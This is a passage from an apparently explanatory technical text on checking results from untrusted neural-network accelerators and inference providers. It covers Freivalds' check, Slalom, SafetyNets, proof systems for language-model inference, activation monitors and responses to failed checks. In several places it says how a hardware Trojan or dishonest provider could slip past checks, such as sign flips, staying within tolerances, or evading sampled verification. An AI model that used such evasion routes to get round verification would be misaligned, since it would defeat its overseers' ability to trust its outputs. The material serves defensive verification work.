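The arithmetic has to be exact, since the test would otherwise reject results that differ only by rounding. The usual solution is to work with integers modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. The prime has to be larger than the whole range of legitimate values. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, warns that a relation can hold modulo p but not for the integers themselves. For example, a value that is off by exactly p would pass, so the processor also has to reject values outside the legitimate range. For floating-point results, *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) uses a variant with normally distributed random numbers and a tolerance. As in acceptance tests, an attacker can still make changes that stay within the tolerance.

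The processor also needs its own trusted copy of the weights. If it took them from the accelerator, replaced weights would pass the test. A hash of the weights is not enough, because the processor has to multiply by the weights themselves. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) makes this point about auditors who hold only a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The buyer in the running example has the quantised network, so they do not have this problem.

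The accelerator must also deliver the claimed product C before the processor draws the random vector r. Otherwise the accelerator could change its answer after learning something about the test. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a protocol that fixes both the inputs and the claimed product before it draws the random vector.

Finally, Freivalds' check covers only the multiplications and additions. ReLU, pooling and rounding are not matrix products, so the trusted processor has to do them itself or repeat them. It then uses its own results as the input for checking the next layer. The accelerator therefore has to output the sums of every layer. The design in the running example outputs only the final scores, so the buyer would have to order the extra outputs from the start.

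Freivalds' check also saves less work on small networks. In LeNet's first layer, applying six filters of 25 weights each at 576 positions takes 86,400 multiplications. The check takes about 18,000, so it reduces the work by a factor of less than five. It saves nothing in a layer that multiplies one list of activations by a weight matrix. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) explains that multiplying the weights by a random vector takes as much work there as calculating the answer.

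The processor can reduce the work per image by preparing part of the test in advance. It picks a secret random number to weight each of the layer's outputs, then calculates once how much each input contributes to the weighted sum of the outputs. For each new image, it only has to compare two weighted sums, one of the inputs and one of the outputs. In LeNet's first layer, this takes 784 + 3,456 = 4,240 multiplications, about a twentieth of the number needed to compute the layer.

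Reusing the secret numbers creates two problems. The chance that some wrong result gets through grows at most in proportion to the number of tests. If that chance is 1 in a trillion for one test, it can reach about 1 in 32,000 after a year at one image per second. Merbaum and colleagues also note that a reused secret leaks over repeated queries. The processor can solve both problems by drawing new numbers every night.

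### Verifiable ASICs, SafetyNets and Slalom

Researchers first applied such checks to untrusted chips because they were concerned about untrusted foundries. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) proposed combining an advanced chip from an untrusted foundry with a slower chip from a trusted one. The advanced chip supplies a mathematical proof that each answer is correct, and the slower chip checks the proof. The guarantee does not depend on what the Trojan does or how it is triggered.

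The proofs took a lot of computation, however. The design, called Zebra, beat a trusted chip doing the calculation directly only when the trusted foundry was more than a decade behind the untrusted one, and only for calculations with tens of thousands of additions and multiplications. On the largest transforms tested, it was two to three times better. The researchers based these results on simulations and cost models, not manufactured chips, and did not test a neural network. Wahby and colleagues also write that a buyer who trusts a modern processor should probably just run the calculation on it. They mention recomputing an untrusted chip's results later on a trusted processor, but leave evaluating this to future work.

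*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) applied this kind of proof to neural networks that run on a cloud server. The client asks the server random questions about the last layer and uses the answers to reduce a claim about the scores to a claim about the values that entered that layer. It works backwards through the network in this way until it has a claim about the image itself, which it can check. The proofs added less than 5% to the server's work, and the client did 8 to 80 times less work than running the network itself would have taken.

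These low overheads apply to networks with three or four layers and unusual components. SafetyNets replaces ReLU with squaring and cannot handle max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each area. A buyer would have to retrain an existing network to use it. The client checks images in batches and rejects the whole batch if one result is wrong. Ghodsi and colleagues state that SafetyNets cannot catch the model's own errors, so it would not detect a backdoor in the weights.

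*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) comes closest to what a buyer of an accelerator needs. It splits the work between an untrusted graphics processor and a trusted enclave, a protected area inside an Intel processor. The graphics processor computes the matrix products and convolutions. The enclave verifies them with Freivalds' check and does everything else itself, including the non-linear steps, which are only about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16.

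With two repetitions per layer, the chance of accepting a wrong result from a 50-layer network was less than 1 in 22 billion. Converting the networks to integers reduced their accuracy by less than 0.5%. Slalom processed VGG16 up to 20 times as fast as the enclave alone. The speedup was only 3.6 times for the standard version of MobileNet, which does less work per layer. Running a network on the graphics processor without checks was at least 50 times as fast as running it in the enclave, so checking reduced the speed by more than half. Checking also required a fast connection, because the enclave and the graphics processor exchanged over 50 megabytes for each VGG16 image.

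### What verified inference costs now

Research has since moved to language models that run on someone else's servers, where the customer typically has no copy of the weights and cannot recompute anything. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which the provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it.

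Proving times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds to prove one token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters. Solberg's Sable proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that such comparisons are rough because the systems differ in hardware, number formats and level of security. The table gives recent measurements. The one for zkLLM, a 2024 system, comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

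| System | What it verifies | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One run of Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | One token from Llama 4 after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 seconds | About 21 seconds |
| Sable | 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Maverick | Every token from Llama 4 | No separate proof | Included in 7 to 33 tokens per second |

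Generating a proof still takes far longer than computing the answer. With Sable, it takes 41 to 50 times as long and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Exact arithmetic also changes the model. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions.

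These proofs make little sense for a buyer who has the weights, because recomputing every answer takes only as much work as computing it the first time. An accelerator built for one network also could not produce the proofs, so the buyer would need another powerful processor, which could recompute the answers instead.

Maverick is more relevant because it avoids proofs. The server does the matrix multiplications, and the customer's computer does the non-linear steps and checks the products. It uses a variant of Freivalds' check that saves work even when a matrix is multiplied by a single vector. An error-correcting code first spreads any error over many values, so checking a few random ones is enough. The server does almost no extra work. The customer can check after every token or check everything in one batch at the end. Batching is faster, but the user sees text before it is verified.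 A buyer of a large accelerator for language models could divide the work in the same way between the accelerator and a trusted processor.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reduces the overhead by checking only random parts of each computation. If a share σ of the work is wrong, k random samples find an error with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^k. With the default settings, however, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong on every response and still pass. The method is meant to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model. A Trojan that changes a single score would alter only a tiny share of the work, so the check would almost certainly miss it.

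### Running two accelerators side by side

A buyer with accelerators from two suppliers can send every image to both and compare the logits. This checks every result without delay, even at speeds that no trusted processor could match. When the logits differ, the trusted processor recomputes that image to find out which accelerator is right. Wahby and colleagues discuss the same arrangement with two foundries and warn that it gives no assurance if the foundries collude. Design tools and licensed blocks that both suppliers use remain a risk here too. The comparison circuit must also be trustworthy, but it is small enough for an engineer to read in full.

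Two copies of the same design are less useful, because a trigger image sets off the Trojan in both. They can still expose a Trojan triggered by a counter if the buyer starts them at different times. Suppose one board starts on Monday and the other on Thursday, and the Trojan activates after 30 days and stays on. For three days, one board will give altered answers while the other is still correct. After that, both will be wrong in the same way, so the buyer has to act on the first mismatches. For a feed-forward network, this check requires only a second board.

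### Monitoring activations and answers

A monitor is a small circuit or program that flags unusual values without checking whether they are correct. For example, it could report any value outside the ranges that the 2L-3W method records at each position in a layer. It doesn't need a second calculation, but it does need access to the layers' values. The buyer has to supply the monitor, because a dishonest supplier could leave gaps in it.

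Narrow ranges cause too many false alarms. If the buyer records the range of values at each position across 1,000 images, a similar new image has up to a 2 in 1,001 chance of setting a new high or low at any given position. LeNet has 5,814 positions, so an ordinary image could fall outside up to about 12 of the ranges on average. Using one wide range for each layer would cause fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

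Some attacks would probably stay within the ranges. The Trojan by Frman and colleagues flips the signs of five to seven weights, which cut accuracy by 48.1% on average in their tests. Flipping a weight's sign doesn't change its magnitude, so a monitor that checks only magnitudes would miss the change. The resulting activations may also look normal, but the researchers would have to run a monitor on them to find out. Monitoring also can't detect a Trojan that changes the logits after the last monitored layer.

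Monitors are better suited to choosing images for recomputation. The trusted processor can recompute every image the monitor flags, as well as the randomly chosen ones, so a false alarm adds only one extra calculation. Counting how often each class appears in the answers would also quickly reveal a Trojan that suppresses one class, as long as the mix of images has not changed. If a class normally makes up a tenth of the images, the chance that it is missing from 100 independent images is less than 3 in 100,000.

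### Isolating the accelerator

Checking answers does not stop a Trojan from copying data or interfering with other parts of the device. The buyer can limit both by putting a trusted gateway between the accelerator and everything else. For the LeNet-sized classifier, the gateway would pass one image at a time to the accelerator and let only ten fixed-length logits out. The accelerator would have no network connection and no access to the memory that holds other programs, the stored results or the trusted copy of the weights.

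Wahby and colleagues list similar requirements for their checking chip. The untrusted chip may affect the checking chip only through the defined connection and must have no contact with other components. They suggest this might require separate power supplies and shielding, since a chip can send signals through its power use. They leave these measures to whoever assembles the system, and acknowledge that eliminating all hidden channels is a research topic in itself.

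Larger accelerators need outside memory, which is harder to isolate. Lee and colleagues note that memory stacked in the same package as the accelerator is less exposed than separate chips, because there is no outside connection to tap. If the memory controller is the untrusted block, a trusted circuit in front of it can encrypt the data and attach a code that reveals any change. The check would then fail if the controller set feature maps to zero. The controller also could not detect a pattern in the image, because it would receive only encrypted pixels. Encryption takes time and energy, and it does not help if the Trojan is in the arithmetic circuits, which must use decrypted values.

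### When a check fails

The device should first replace the doubtful answer with the trusted processor's result or a safe default, such as sending the part to a human inspector. Wahby and colleagues suggest a fail-safe, such as a kill switch, for a chip that returns wrong answers or stops responding. But if one mismatch shuts the device down, an attacker who knows the trigger can shut it down at will. The device can avoid this by switching to a slower mode that runs entirely on the trusted processor.

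The engineer should then save the image, the images before it, both sets of logits and the time since the last reset. Restarting anything first may erase the state that activated the Trojan. Running the same image again, first without a reset and then after reloading the bitstream, helps narrow down the cause.

| What happens when the image runs again | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Wrong every time, also on a second board | An error or Trojan that depends on the image |
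| Wrong until the engineer reloads the bitstream | A counter or another value carried over from earlier images |
| Wrong on one board only | Damage to that board, or tampering with it |
| Right every time | A passing fault such as a flipped bit, or a trigger that needs a sequence of images |

The engineer should also repeat the trusted calculation on another computer, since that calculation can be wrong too. If the mismatch is real and repeatable, the buyer should take all devices with the same design out of unsupervised use, because they probably share the problem. The stored images can show whether similar cases were missed earlier.

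False alarms are rare if the circuit should match the quantised network bit for bit, so each mismatch is worth investigating. They become a serious problem when the comparison needs a tolerance. A camera that takes one picture per second produces 86,400 results a day. If the buyer recomputes all of them and 0.1% of honest results exceed the tolerance, the check will raise about 86 false alarms a day, while a Trojan that alters one result in a million would add about one real alarm every 12 days. Staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Recomputing only 1% of the results reduces the false alarms to about one a day, but it reduces the real ones in the same proportion.

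A test with no false alarms may not settle how often they will occur in use. Song found no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6 per million. At that rate, a response with 315 independent samples would wrongly fail about once in 2,000 times, whereas Song's target is for an honest service to fail to produce a proof at most about once in a million responses. A buyer who has to use a tolerance should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on a design built in-house. If the buyer can accept one interruption per given number of results, the test should cover at least that many results.
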